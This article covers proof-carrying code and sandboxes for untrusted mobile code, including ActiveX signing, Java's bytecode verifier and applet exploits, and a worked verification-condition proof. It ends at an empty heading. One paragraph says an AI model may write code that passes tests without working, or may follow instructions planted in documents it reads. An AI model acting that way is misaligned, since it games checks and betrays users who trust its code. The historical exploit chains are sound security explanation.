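# Proof-carrying code, mobile-code sandboxes and the certification of untrusted AI-written code

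## The problem of running a stranger's program

Mobile code is software that comes from elsewhere and runs on the receiver's machine, such as an applet in a web page, a module for a browser or an extension for an operating system. The receiver often knows nothing about its author. Since the mid-1990s, researchers and companies have looked for ways to run such programs safely. Java's designers had the receiving machine type-check each program on arrival. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that each program should come with a formal proof that it is safe. Later systems, including Google's Native Client, the eBPF verifier in Linux and WebAssembly, combined checks before execution with guards at run time, in varying proportions. AI models now write a large amount of code and have begun to write proofs about it, which gives these methods a new use.

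Two developments made the problem pressing. Until then, most people had run programs they bought in a shop or an administrator installed, but by 1996 the leading browsers could fetch and start a program just because someone opened a page. Operating systems were also beginning to accept code from applications. *Extensibility, Safety and Performance in the SPIN Operating System* (Bershad, Savage and colleagues, 1995) described a system that let applications add code to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which can access all of the machine's memory. A faulty or hostile extension in the kernel can crash the machine or expose every user's data.

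### A packet filter in the kernel

A packet filter is a routine that checks each packet arriving from the network and determines whether a given application needs it. The application could do this itself, but then the kernel would have to copy every packet from its own memory into the application's. In *The BSD Packet Filter*, McCanne and Jacobson (1992) put the filter inside the kernel, where it discards unwanted packets before the kernel copies them.

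*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents a filter that gives an application every packet addressed to one TCP port, a number that identifies a service on the receiving machine. The port number's position in a packet varies, so the filter calculates it by taking four bits from one of the packet's bytes, multiplying them by 4 and adding 16. The result can be as high as 76, while the shortest Ethernet packet has 64 bytes. If the filter's author forgot to compare the result with the packet's length, the filter could read past the end of a short packet into adjacent kernel memory, and the packet's sender would control how far.

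The party that supplies the filter is the code producer. The party that must decide whether to run it, here the operating system, is the code consumer. A safety policy is the consumer's exact statement of what a program may do. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters has four rules:

1. The filter reads only the packet and a small scratch memory.
2. The filter writes only to the scratch memory.
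3. All branches go forward.
4. The filter does not change the registers whose contents the kernel needs afterwards.

The rules on reading and writing ensure memory safety, which means that a program accesses only the memory it may access, and only in permitted ways. Allowing only forward branches rules out loops, so the filter always finishes.

A verifier is the consumer's program that accepts or rejects code before it runs. It is sound if all the code it accepts obeys the policy. A verifier that rejected every filter would be sound but useless, because soundness does not require accepting safe code. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the packet filter, it includes, besides the verifier, the wording of the policy, the hardware, the mathematical model of the processor, and the assumption that the kernel passes the filter valid addresses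 and a packet of at least 64 bytes. Necula and Lee's model of the DEC Alpha processor left out the cache and instruction timing, so their guarantee did not cover anything a program might do through either.

### Trusting a signature

In 1996 Microsoft introduced ActiveX controls, pieces of native machine code that a web page could have Internet Explorer download and start. They ran with all the user's rights and outside any sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can access. Instead of restricting them, Microsoft offered Authenticode, a system of digital signatures that identified who wrote them.

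Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996) explained how publishers sign code and browsers check it. The publisher runs the code through a one-way hash function, which produces a short digest, and encrypts the digest with a private key to make a signature. The signature travels with the code, together with a certificate in which an authority such as VeriSign vouches for the publisher's name. The browser recomputes the digest and compares it with the signed one. A match shows who signed the code and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate cost $20 a year for an individual and $400 for a company, and applicants pledged not to sign malicious code.

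Fred McLain, a programmer from the Seattle area, soon tested the pledge. In June 1996 he posted a control named Exploder, which shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer, and in August he signed it with an individual's certificate from VeriSign. In *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996), Microsoft conceded that Authenticode does not check for bugs or malicious intent, but defended it as a way to hold publishers accountable. VeriSign revoked the certificate some weeks later. According to *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a section of O'Reilly's handbook *Web Security and Commerce*, however, Internet Explorer 3.0 could not look up revocations. Its users could go on running the control until Microsoft released version 3.0.1.

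Defenders of ActiveX took the episode as proof that the system worked, since VeriSign had identified a hostile publisher and withdrawn his credentials. Critics answered that McLain had been open about what he was doing. The critics had the stronger argument, because a publisher can be held accountable only after the damage is done, and only if the victim can trace it. O'Reilly pointed out that a running control could erase the records that would identify its author.

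The name on a certificate could also be wrong. In January 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to an impostor. Microsoft (2001) warned customers that browsers could not find the list of revoked certificates, because VeriSign's code-signing certificates did not include its location. Microsoft had to produce an update for every version of Windows since 1995.

Legitimate controls with mistakes in them turned out to be a larger problem than malicious ones. The CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) reported that very few overtly malicious controls existed, and that attackers who "repurposed" legitimate ones were a much greater concern. For example, a signed control might delete temporary files using a file name supplied by the web page. Any other page could then invoke it with the name of a file that Windows needs.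 The signature would still be valid, but it would identify the publisher rather than the attacker. An attacker can also keep offering an old, vulnerable version after the publisher has fixed it.

*Vulnerability Detection in ActiveX Controls through Automated Fuzz Testing* (2008) gave a clearer picture of how common such mistakes were. Dormann and Plakosh collected 5,956 downloadable controls. Developers had declared 3,097 of them safe for web pages to call or to start with data. The researchers fed these 3,097 controls malformed input, mostly very long strings and the integer −1. Of these, 705, or about 23 percent, crashed, and 284 of those crashed in ways that an attacker could probably exploit. The tests were crude and would have missed subtler faults.

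Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) announced that the new Edge browser would not support ActiveX. The stated reason was that HTML5 and other web standards had replaced most uses of ActiveX controls, so security was not the only reason. Office documents can still contain ActiveX controls, but Microsoft now disables them by default and advises against re-enabling them. A Microsoft engineer's timeline, reproduced by IBM, dates that change to October 2024 for Office 2024 and April 2025 for Microsoft 365, and gives no date for removal.

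Signing a program takes the producer little effort and the machine almost no computing time. The user bears the risk and can only accept or refuse the program as a whole. Li Gong, of the Java security team, challenged the defenders of ActiveX to configure Windows 95 so that a control could read and write in only one directory.

### Interpreting, guarding or checking

The other answers deal with the program's behaviour instead of its author's identity. In McCanne and Jacobson's system, the kernel interprets the filter, carrying out its instructions one at a time instead of running the code directly on the processor. It terminates the filter if an instruction would access memory outside the permitted area. Interpretation slows the processing of every packet. On a trace of 200,000 packets, Necula and Lee found interpreted filters about ten times slower than their own, which ran as machine code.

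Guarding the code at run time has less overhead. Software fault isolation does this by adding instructions to the machine code that keep its memory accesses and jumps inside a fixed region. Necula and Lee's filters, which needed no guards, ran about 25 percent faster than filters with guards.

Checking the code before it runs moves the work to load time. One way is to accept only programs in a type-safe language, whose rules prevent stray memory accesses. SPIN did this with Modula-3, but had to add a compiler to the trusted computing base. Another is proof-carrying code, in which the producer supplies a proof and the consumer checks it. For Necula and Lee's filters, the check took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. Their port filter made up for that delay after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreted version, and after 28,000 compared with the guarded one. At their network's rate of about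 1,000 packets a second, that took roughly one second and half a minute, respectively. The remaining work fell to the producer, who had to find the proof.

Rubin and Geer concluded in *Mobile code security* (1998) that a combination of methods was probably best, and most later systems do combine methods.

### Why a verifier must reject some safe programs

An ideal verifier would always give an answer, accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Nobody can build one for an unrestricted programming language, because a producer could then write a filter that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the filter's own text. The filter would overwrite kernel memory if the verdict was "safe" and return without touching anything if it was "unsafe", so either verdict would be wrong.

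Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1951. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, the property is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many to search.

A sound verifier therefore rejects any program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. For example, a filter might overwrite kernel memory only if *n*² + *n* is odd, where *n* is a whole number in the packet. This filter is safe because *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), and one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. A verifier that cannot work this out has to reject the filter.

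Restricting the language makes the verifier's task easier. A filter without loops has a finite number of paths, so a verifier can in principle check them all, though thirty yes-or-no branches in a row already give about a billion. The drawback is that producers must avoid even harmless loops. Producers can also add run-time tests where safety is hard to prove. For example, an instruction that compares a computed position with the packet's length makes it easy to prove that the position lies inside the packet, but slows the filter slightly.

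A certificate is data shipped with the program that lets the consumer check, with little computation, that the program meets the policy. Finding a proof can take ingenuity and any amount of time, but checking one is mechanical because each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Necula and Lee's proof checker was only about five pages of C. The certificate for the odd-looking filter above would contain the argument about neighbouring numbers. Rice's theorem still applies, and under any fixed, sound set of rules some safe programs have no proof. But the proof is now found by the producer, who usually has some idea why the program is safe and can rewrite it if the proof fails.

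### Confined, correct and benign

People often confuse three claims about a program. A program is confined if it stays within the safety policy. It is correct if it meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. It is benign if running it harms no one.

The port filter shows that a program can have some of these properties without the others. If its author typed the wrong port number, the filter would satisfy all four rules but deliver the wrong packets, so it would be confined but not correct. Another filter might select exactly the packets that contain other users' passwords and pass them to an application that collects passwords. That filter would be confined, because the policy lets it read the whole packet, and correct by the specification its author had in mind, but it would not be benign. Many of the ActiveX controls that crashed in 2008 were presumably benign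 but neither correct nor confined.

Each claim needs different evidence. A kernel can enforce confinement automatically because one policy can serve for every packet filter. Correctness needs a separate specification for each program, and a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Nobody has a formal definition of "benign", because whether a program does harm depends on who runs it, on what data and for what purpose, and a policy can capture only part of this.

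Code from an AI model poses the same problem as code from a stranger, even when the user asked for it. Nobody can determine the model's intent, if it has one, from the program's text. The model's training may have rewarded code that passes the tests over code that works, or the model may have read a document in which someone planted instructions. A signature from the company that runs the model would, like McLain's, show where the code came from, but not whether it is competent or well meant.

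## The Java bytecode verifier, from 1995 to the end of applets

Sun Microsystems released the Java language in mid-1995 along with a web browser, HotJava, and Netscape soon built Java into Navigator 2.0. A Java compiler translates a program into bytecode, which is a set of instructions for an imaginary processor called the Java Virtual Machine. Software on each real computer imitates this processor. Browsers downloaded applets, the small programs in web pages, as bytecode.

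*Java bytecode verification* (Leroy, 2003) describes the sandbox that confined these applets. Bytecode works with references to objects instead of memory addresses. An applet can reach files and the network only through Java's class library, whose methods call a component named the Security Manager before any sensitive operation. The bytecode verifier prevents an applet from bypassing these restrictions, for example by turning an integer into an object reference or by calling one of the library's private methods.

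### Running a method on types

The virtual machine keeps temporary values on a stack, and arguments and local variables in numbered registers. Most of its roughly 200 instructions require values of particular types. For example, `iadd` replaces the two integers at the top of the stack with their sum.

The verifier checks that every instruction operates on values of the right types, that the stack never overflows or underflows, and that execution never leaves the method's code or lands in the middle of an instruction. It also checks that the method never reads a register before writing to it or uses an object before the constructor that initializes it has run. The verifier does this before the code runs because testing it all at every step would make programs much slower. Some checks, such as whether an array index is within bounds, must wait until run time.

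James Gosling and Frank Yellin of Sun designed the original algorithm. It executes each method with types in place of values, so it records that a register holds an integer but not the integer's value. For example, a method `deposit` receives an account and an integer amount, and adds the amount to the account's balance. At the start, the stack is empty, register 0 has type `Account` and register 1 has type `int`.

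| Instruction | What the machine does | Types on the stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| `aload_0` | pushes the account | `Account` |
| `aload_0` | pushes it again | `Account`, `Account` |
| `getfield balance` | replaces the top account with its balance | `int`, `Account` |
| `iload_1` | pushes the amount | `int`, `int`, `Account` |
| `iadd` | replaces the two integers with their sum | `int`, `Account` |
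| `putfield balance` | stores the sum in the account | empty |
| `return` | ends the method | |

Each instruction gets operands of the types it needs, so the verifier accepts the method. Suppose an attacker replaces the second instruction with `iload_1`. The stack then has an `int` on top, but `getfield balance` needs an `Account` there. The verifier has no rule for that case, so it rejects the method. A machine that ran it anyway would treat the amount as a memory address and read whatever was stored there. An attacker who edited the first instruction instead could make such a machine write to an address of their choice.

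When one method calls another, the verifier relies on the called method's declared argument and result types, and checks that method separately. This approach is sound because if the rules allow an instruction to operate on certain types, it cannot cause a type error on any values of those types. Several researchers proved this formally, including Cornelia Pusch, who used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

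### Joins and loops

When two paths through a method meet, the verifier has to combine the types it has recorded for each path. For example, if `Savings` and `Checking` are both subclasses of `Account`, and one branch puts a `Savings` object in register 2 while the other puts a `Checking` object there, the verifier gives the register the type `Account`, the most specific type that covers both. If one branch leaves an integer in the register and the other an object, no useful type covers both, so no later instruction may read the register. If the branches leave stacks of different heights, the verifier rejects the method.

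In symbols, let in(*p*) be the types before instruction *p*, and out(*p*) the types after it. The rule for the instruction gives out(*p*) from in(*p*), and at every point except the method's entry

in(*p*) = lub { out(*q*) : *q* can run immediately before *p* }

where lub, the least upper bound, is the most specific common type.

Loops make these equations circular, so the verifier solves them by repetition. Suppose that register 2 holds a `Savings` object when a loop starts and that the loop's body replaces it with a `Checking` object. The verifier first checks the body assuming that the register has type `Savings`. At the jump back to the start, the register has type `Checking`, so the verifier merges the two types into `Account` and checks the body again. If the body uses a field that only `Savings` objects have, this second check fails. Otherwise, the next merge gives `Account` again,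 and the verifier has reached a fixed point. The process always ends because merging can only make a type more general, and this can happen only finitely many times. Leroy reports that the verifier usually examines each instruction at most twice.

Like any sound verifier, this one rejects some safe programs. A method might store either an integer or an object in a register, depending on a flag, and test the same flag before reading the register. The verifier tracks types but not the flag's value, so it rejects the method. Pascal Brisset and Alessandro Coglio independently proposed an algorithm that accepts more programs because it examines every combination of types separately instead of merging them. But *N* conditionals in a row can produce 2^*N* combinations, which makes the pure form of the algorithm impractical.

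Sun also simplified the merge by postponing some type checks until run time. Two classes can share two interfaces (lists of methods that a class must provide), neither more specific than the other, so there may be no single most specific common type. Sun's verifier therefore treated every interface as the most general object type, and the virtual machine checked at each interface call that the object had the method.

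### The attacks of 1996

In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) reported a series of attacks on HotJava and Netscape Navigator 2.0. The most serious began with a gap in the verifier that let an applet create its own class loader, the object that finds the code for each class a program names. An applet with its own class loader could control what those names meant, so the constructor of the library's `ClassLoader` class raised an exception if an applet called it. The Java language requires a subclass's constructor to call its parent's constructor first and does not let it catch an exception from that call, but the verifier did not enforce this rule on bytecode. An applet could therefore catch the exception and end up with a working class loader.

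The researchers then used the loader to break type safety. Two classes in an applet, A and B, might both refer to a class named C. The loader could give A one version of C and give B another in which private fields were public. When A passed B an object of class C, B could read and change fields that should have been private. The machine did not detect the switch because it connected class names only loosely with the classes behind them. An applet could change almost any variable this way, including those that the Security Manager used to make its decisions.

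Other attacks did not involve the verifier. Applets were allowed to connect only to the server they came from. The browser enforced this by looking up the addresses of that server and of the machine the applet wanted to reach, and it allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. An attacker who ran a name server could make it return two addresses for one name, the attacker's own and that of a machine behind the victim's firewall. The applet could then connect to the machine behind the firewall. Researchers demonstrated the flaw with an applet that exploited an old hole in the mail program sendmail to run Unix commands.

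Dean and colleagues attributed these failures to Sun's design of Java, which had no formal definition of what a program means, no exact security policy and no identified trusted computing base. The verifier was only one of many parts that had to be correct. Java lets a program treat an array of `Savings` objects as an array of `Account` objects, so the virtual machine also had to check at run time that the program did not store a `Checking` object in it. Library programmers had to remember to call the Security Manager, and if they forgot, the applet got access. The researchers concluded that Java could not easily be made secure without significant redesign, but suspected that competing systems would have done no better under the same scrutiny.

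### What the formal work found

Nobody could prove the verifier sound while its type system was described only informally. Researchers began writing a formal description and found that two features of bytecode caused most of the difficulty.

The verifier had trouble with subroutines, which are pieces of code inside a method that can be called from several places in it. Compilers used them for Java's `finally` clause, which has to run however the preceding block ends. Suppose that register 0 contains an integer at one call and nothing at another. The verifier merges the two cases when it enters the subroutine and marks the register as unreadable. The code after the first call can then no longer use the integer, even though the subroutine never touched it.

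Sun's verifier solved this by working out which registers each subroutine used and restoring the caller's types for the rest. But nothing in the bytecode marks where a subroutine ends, and Sun's specification explained the procedure only informally. Raymie Stata and Martín Abadi gave the first formal account, in which a separate analysis assigns each instruction to a subroutine before type checking begins. Their account covered a small part of the language, without exceptions or object creation.

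Stephen Freund and John Mitchell studied subroutines together with object creation and found a hole in Sun's verifier. In Java bytecode, the instruction `new` creates an object with default field values, and a later instruction calls its constructor. The program may not use the object until the constructor returns. The stack usually holds several references to the object, so the verifier labels each with the position of the `new` instruction that created it. When the constructor returns, the verifier marks every reference with that label as ready to use. This works only if no two unfinished objects have the same label. A method that twice called a subroutine containing `new` could have two such objects, run the constructor on only one, and use both. The remedy was to forbid unfinished objects across subroutine calls or make them unreadable.

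Leroy notes that using an object before its constructor finishes does not break type safety, because the default values in its fields have the right types. Such use can still compromise security, since constructors set up conditions that the rest of a class relies on. The constructor of `ClassLoader`, for example, contained the check that stopped applets from creating class loaders.

By 2003 researchers had used proof assistants to prove several versions of the verifier correct, and Leroy considered the technique well understood. He also observed that most known applet attacks exploited bugs in the class library without breaking type safety, so even a perfect verifier would not have stopped them.

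### Shipping the types with the code

Sun also wanted Java on smart cards and mobile phones, which had little memory for a verifier. A typical Java smart card had 1 or 2 kilobytes of working memory and a processor about a thousand times slower than a personal computer's. The table of types that the verifier builds and revises would not fit in working memory. The card also had 16 to 32 kilobytes of rewritable permanent memory, but writing to it took at least a thousand times longer than writing to working memory and gradually wore it out.

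In 1998 Eva and Kristoffer Rose proposed lightweight bytecode verification, inspired by Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code. The code producer computes the types at each branch target and sends them with the program as a certificate. The receiving device then checks, in one pass through the code, that these types satisfy the verifier's dataflow equations.

In the loop described earlier, the certificate would state that register 2 has type `Account` at the start of the loop. When the verifier first reaches that point, the register has type `Savings`. The verifier confirms that this is a kind of `Account` and continues with `Account`. At the jump back to the start, the register has type `Checking`, which is also a kind of `Account`, so the verifier accepts the loop in one pass. If a dishonest producer wrote `Savings` in the certificate, the check at the jump would fail. A false certificate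 can make the verifier reject a safe program but not accept an unsafe one, so neither the certificate nor the compiler that wrote it is part of the trusted computing base.

The certificate could stay in permanent memory because the device only had to read it. But certificates were about half the size of the code they described, and the gain in speed was modest because the ordinary algorithm needed few passes. Eva Rose later made certificates smaller by leaving out types that the device could work out during its single pass. Sun used lightweight verification in the KVM, its virtual machine for small devices, and Gerwin Klein and Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle to prove the method sound and complete.

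Leroy worked on a different solution for smart cards. It rewrote programs before they reached the card so that each register kept one type throughout a method. The rewriting made typical programs grow by less than 2 percent.

Java 6 brought lightweight verification to ordinary computers in 2006. The compiler writes the types at branch targets into the class file's `StackMapTable` attribute, and the virtual machine checks them in a single pass. At first, the virtual machine could fall back on the old algorithm if this check failed. Java 7 removed that option in 2011 for class files in its new format and banned the subroutine instructions from them. The virtual machine still checks older class files with the old algorithm.

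Stack maps are therefore a widely deployed form of proof-carrying code, though with a much weaker theorem than Necula and Lee intended. They prove that a method is well typed, but the consumer can't use them to determine which files it will open. Most programmers have never heard of them, because the compiler already has the types and can record them with almost no extra work. Tools that modify bytecode have to recompute them, which WebAssembly later avoided by building the necessary structure into the language.

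### The exploits of 2012 and 2013

Java's most serious security crisis came after all this work on the verifier. Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, called Java the number one attack vector for cybercriminals in 2013 and 2014. *Java Every-Days*, a 2013 Black Hat talk, described a shift in research from corrupting memory to abusing reflection, the part of the library that lets a program inspect and manipulate classes while it runs.

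The attacks exploited the way Java checked permissions. When a program asks to open a file, for example, the Security Manager inspects the call stack, the list of methods that have been called but have not yet finished. It refuses if any of them belongs to a class without permission. A trusted library method can authorize an operation itself, in which case the inspection stops at that method and does not check its callers. Some library methods checked only their immediate caller instead of the whole stack, so an applet could get past them by having a trusted class make the call.

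In August 2012 attackers were exploiting a pair of flaws in Java 7 known as CVE-2012-4681. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, describe an exploit with the same steps:

1. The applet creates a `Statement`, a library object that stores a method call for later. The stored call would switch off the Security Manager. This is harmless so far, because the object also records the applet's limited permissions in a private field.
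2. The applet uses one flaw to load `SunToolkit`, a library class that applets may not normally load.
3. It uses the other flaw to call a method of `SunToolkit` that opens up private fields.
4. It replaces the recorded permissions with a set that allows everything, and runs the statement.

Every step was well typed, so the applet passed verification. The fault was in the class library, which gave the applet a forbidden class and access to a private field. The Security Manager applied its rules correctly, but to permissions that the attacker had forged.

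CVE-2013-0422, which attackers were using by January 2013, also combined two flaws. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2013-0422*, a public method in Java's management library returned an object that should have been private and that would load any class by name. The other flaw was in a check meant to identify the caller. When the applet used reflection to call reflection, the check wrongly identified the library's own code as the caller and allowed the request. CERT Coordination Center's *Java 7 fails to restrict access to privileged code* (2013) explains that the applet could then replace the Security Manager and gain full privileges. The flaws were again in the library and in the code that decided whether the Security Manager's restrictions applied.

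Oracle, which had taken over Java from Sun, released a fix within days and made browsers ask before running unsigned applets. The security company Immunity found that the fix closed only the reflection flaw. The CERT Coordination Center advised people to disable Java in their browsers even after updating, unless they absolutely needed it.

In 2016, Holzinger and colleagues published an analysis of patterns in 87 such exploits from public sources, which they narrowed to 61 that were distinct and still worked. Of these, 56 broke out of the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two made the machine unusable. Most exploits combined several weaknesses, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

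| Weakness | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Use of restricted library classes | 32 |
| Loading classes that should be off limits | 31 |
| Defining a new class with full privileges | 31 |
| Access to private methods and fields through reflection | 28 |
| Trusted code that makes calls on an attacker's behalf | 22 |
| Methods that consider only their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
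| Flaws in restoring stored objects, or confusion of types | 9 |
| Running an attacker's code with full privileges | 7 |

Almost all of these are failures of the library. Only four of the 61 exploits confused one type with another, which a faulty verifier would typically allow, though it can have other causes. The counts are a poor guide to how often criminals used each weakness, since 52 of the original 87 exploits came from one research company, Security Explorations. The verifier also failed at least once in this period. Criminals widely exploited CVE-2012-1723, a flaw in how the virtual machine checked bytecode, which Oracle patched in June 2012.

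The library had become too large to protect. Java 1.0 had eight core packages. Java 7 began with four packages that applets were not allowed to use, and by 2016 Java 8 had 47 such packages. One careless public method in any of them could help an applet escape the sandbox. Patches often closed one hole without fixing the underlying problem, so attackers could replace the blocked step with a similar one. An exploit for a flaw from 2013 still worked on a 2016 version of Java 8 after minor changes.

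### The end of applets and the Security Manager

Meanwhile, browser makers dropped the plug-in interface that applets depended on, Chrome in 2015 and Firefox in 2017. Oracle deprecated the applet API in 2017, advising developers to stop using the classes from which they built applets. In 2018 it removed its browser plug-in from Java 11.

Oracle deprecated the Security Manager next, for reasons set out in the 2021 proposal, OpenJDK's *JEP 411*. With applets gone, hostile code from the web was no longer a significant threat to Java. The Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. It also took a lot of work to maintain, because hundreds of permission checks ran through the library and Oracle had to test every new feature against them.

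Oracle had hoped since Java 1.2 that developers would use the Security Manager to limit the damage from mistakes in their own programs, but few did. They had to list every permission a program needed, including those for the libraries it used, and many granted every permission instead. The checks were also slow. Oracle now preferred to strengthen the boundaries between parts of the Java library and to isolate the whole Java process using mechanisms outside it.

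Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* recommends replacing it with containers, virtual machines that imitate a whole computer, or operating-system sandboxes. Java 26 then removed the applet API in March 2026. OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) lists the loss of the Security Manager and the lack of browser support among the reasons. Updates to Java 8 still support applets for the few old browsers that can run them, according to Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025).

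In its account of the Security Manager's decline, Oracle attributes the end of applets mainly to a change in how people distribute software. Years of escapes from the sandbox had also given browser makers and users good reason to get rid of applets, but Oracle's account leaves this out.

The Java Virtual Machine still verifies application classes by default when it loads them, on servers and personal computers, though it normally trusts the core classes that come with it. The verifier now mainly protects against bugs in compilers and in tools that modify bytecode. A program that passes verification can read any file its user can read, unless something outside Java prevents it.

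## Proof-carrying code: the producer supplies the proof, 1996 to 1997

The original Java verifier had to work out why a program was safe without help from the code producer, so it could establish only simple facts about types. In proof-carrying code, the producer supplies a proof of safety. Necula and Lee took the idea from Standard ML, a programming language with a mathematical proof that every well-typed program is safe. Machine code compiled from an ML program is safe too, but a stranger who receives it without the source can't tell. Attaching a proof to the machine code lets the recipient check that it is safe.

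Necula and Lee won the best paper award at OSDI, an operating systems conference, in 1996 for their work on packet filters. In his 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula set out more of the theory, including the treatment of loops, and applied the method to a second problem. He later explained the method for students in a textbook chapter of the same name.

### From the policy to the running program

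The consumer begins by publishing a safety policy, which consists of safety rules and an interface. The safety rules list the operations a program may carry out and the condition under which each is safe. For example, loading a word from memory is safe if the program may read that address. The interface states what will be true when the consumer calls the program, and what the program must make true before it returns or calls one of the consumer's own functions. The rest happens in three stages:

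1. **Certification.** The producer compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and packs the machine code and the proof into one file.
2. **Validation.** From the code it has received, the consumer computes a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the enclosed proof is a proof of that formula.
3. **Execution.** The consumer runs the machine code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

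Necula and Lee illustrated a policy with a kernel that keeps a table with one entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. A process may install code in the kernel that reads both words of its own entry, but the code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the entry's address in register r0 before it calls the code. The interface then includes a precondition, a formula that the kernel guarantees at the start:

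readable(r0) ∧ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem(r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

Here mem(*a*) is the content of memory at address *a*, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Software fault isolation cannot enforce a rule that depends on the tag's value, and Java bytecode's types cannot express such a rule. Necula and Lee wrote a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data word when the tag permits it. The file containing the code and its proof was 340 bytes, and the kernel's checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.

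### Computing the verification condition

The consumer computes the formula by a method that Robert Floyd published in 1967. The method works backwards through the program and gives each line *i* a formula VC(*i*), which must be true just before that line runs for the code from there on to be safe. Necula's 1997 rules for five instructions are as follows, where *s* and *d* are registers and *x* is a register or a number.

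| Instruction at line *i* | Effect | VC(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| `ADD s, x, d` | puts *s* + *x* in *d* | VC(*i* + 1) with *s* + *x* in place of *d* |
| `LD d, n(s)` | loads *d* from address *s* + *n* | readable(*s* + *n*) ∧ (VC(*i* + 1) with mem(*s* + *n*) in place of *d*) |
| `BEQ s, n` | skips the next *n* lines if *s* = 0 | (*s* = 0 ⇒ VC(*i* + *n* + 1)) ∧ (*s* ≠ 0 ⇒ VC(*i* + 1)) |
| `RET` | returns to the consumer | the postcondition |
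| `INV I` | none: it marks an invariant | *I* |

The rule for `ADD` turns a requirement on the result into a requirement on the inputs. If the code after `ADD s, 1, d` is safe whenever *d* is less than 10, then the code including the `ADD` is safe whenever *s* + 1 is less than 10. The rule for `LD` does the same and also requires that the program be allowed to read the address. For `BEQ`, the formula covers both branches, and the proof can assume that the tested condition is true on one and false on the other. The postcondition is whatever the interface requires when the program returns.

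`INV` exists because of loops. The formula for the start of a loop depends on the formula for its end, which depends on the start again, so a purely backward calculation would never finish. The producer therefore writes an invariant into the loop, a statement that is supposed to hold every time execution reaches that line. The backward calculation stops there and uses the invariant as the formula. The consumer requires an invariant at the target of every backward branch, and puts the precondition at the top of the program as an invariant too. The verification condition for the whole program is then

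for every line *i* with an invariant *I*, and for all values of the registers and memory: *I* ⇒ VC(*i* + 1)

This is a proof by induction. The precondition holds when the program starts, and if one invariant holds, the code that follows it ensures that the next invariant reached also holds. A Java stack map is the same kind of invariant, but it describes only types.

### A loop worked by hand

Suppose that a kernel lets its users install a routine that adds up the words of a packet. The kernel puts the address of the first 8-byte word in r0, the number of words in r1 and zero in r2, where the routine is to leave the total. The routine may read these words and no other memory. The precondition is

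*Pre*: r1 ≥ 0 ∧ for every whole number *j* with 0 ≤ *j* < r1, readable(r0 + 8*j*)

The kernel demands nothing when the routine returns, so the postcondition is simply "true". A producer sends this program:

| Line | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `INV Pre` | the precondition, which the kernel adds |
| 1 | `INV I` | the loop starts here |
| 2 | `BEQ r1, 5` | if no words are left, go to line 8 |
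| 3 | `LD r3, 0(r0)` | load the next word |
| 4 | `ADD r2, r3, r2` | add it to the total |
| 5 | `ADD r0, 8, r0` | move on to the following word |
| 6 | `ADD r1, -1, r1` | one word fewer is left |
| 7 | `BR -7` | go back to line 1 |
| 8 | `RET` | return |

At the start of each round, r0 points to the first word not yet added and r1 holds the number of words left to add. The formula *Pre* is therefore true each time, and the producer can reuse it as the invariant *I*.

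The kernel now works backwards, treating the registers as ordinary whole numbers for simplicity. VC(8) is "true". An unconditional branch takes the formula of its target, so VC(7) is *I*. Lines 6 and 5 replace r1 with r1 − 1 and r0 with r0 + 8, which turns *I* into

*I*′: r1 − 1 ≥ 0 ∧ for every *j* with 0 ≤ *j* < r1 − 1, readable(r0 + 8 + 8*j*)

Line 4 changes only r2, which *I*′ does not mention, so VC(4) is also *I*′. The load at line 3 adds a requirement, and the branch at line 2 adds the two cases:

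VC(3) = readable(r0) ∧ *I*′

VC(2) = (r1 = 0 ⇒ true) ∧ (r1 ≠ 0 ⇒ readable(r0) ∧ *I*′)

The program has two invariants, so the verification condition has two parts, *Pre* ⇒ *I* and *I* ⇒ VC(2). The producer can prove *Pre* ⇒ *I* immediately because the formulas are identical. To prove *I* ⇒ VC(2), assume *I*. If r1 = 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise r1 is at least 1, so *I* with *j* = 0 gives readable(r0), and r1 − 1 is at least 0. Now take any *j* with 0 ≤ *j* < r1 − 1. Then *j* + 1 is less than r1, so *I* gives readable(r0 + 8(*j* + 1)), which is readable(r0 + 8 + 8*j*), the last condition VC(2) requires.

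If the producer had put the load before the test, the formula would have required readable(r0) even when r1 = 0. *I* does not make any address readable when r1 = 0, so the producer could not have found a proof. This mistake is common, and with an empty packet it would have made the kernel read memory past the packet's end.

The kernel does not have to trust the invariant, because the formula requires the producer to prove it as well as use it. If a dishonest producer wrote "every address is readable" as *I*, the second part would be easy to prove, but *Pre* ⇒ *I* would be impossible to prove. An invariant of "true" would make *Pre* ⇒ *I* trivial, but the producer could not use it to prove that r0 is readable.

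### Proof checking as type checking

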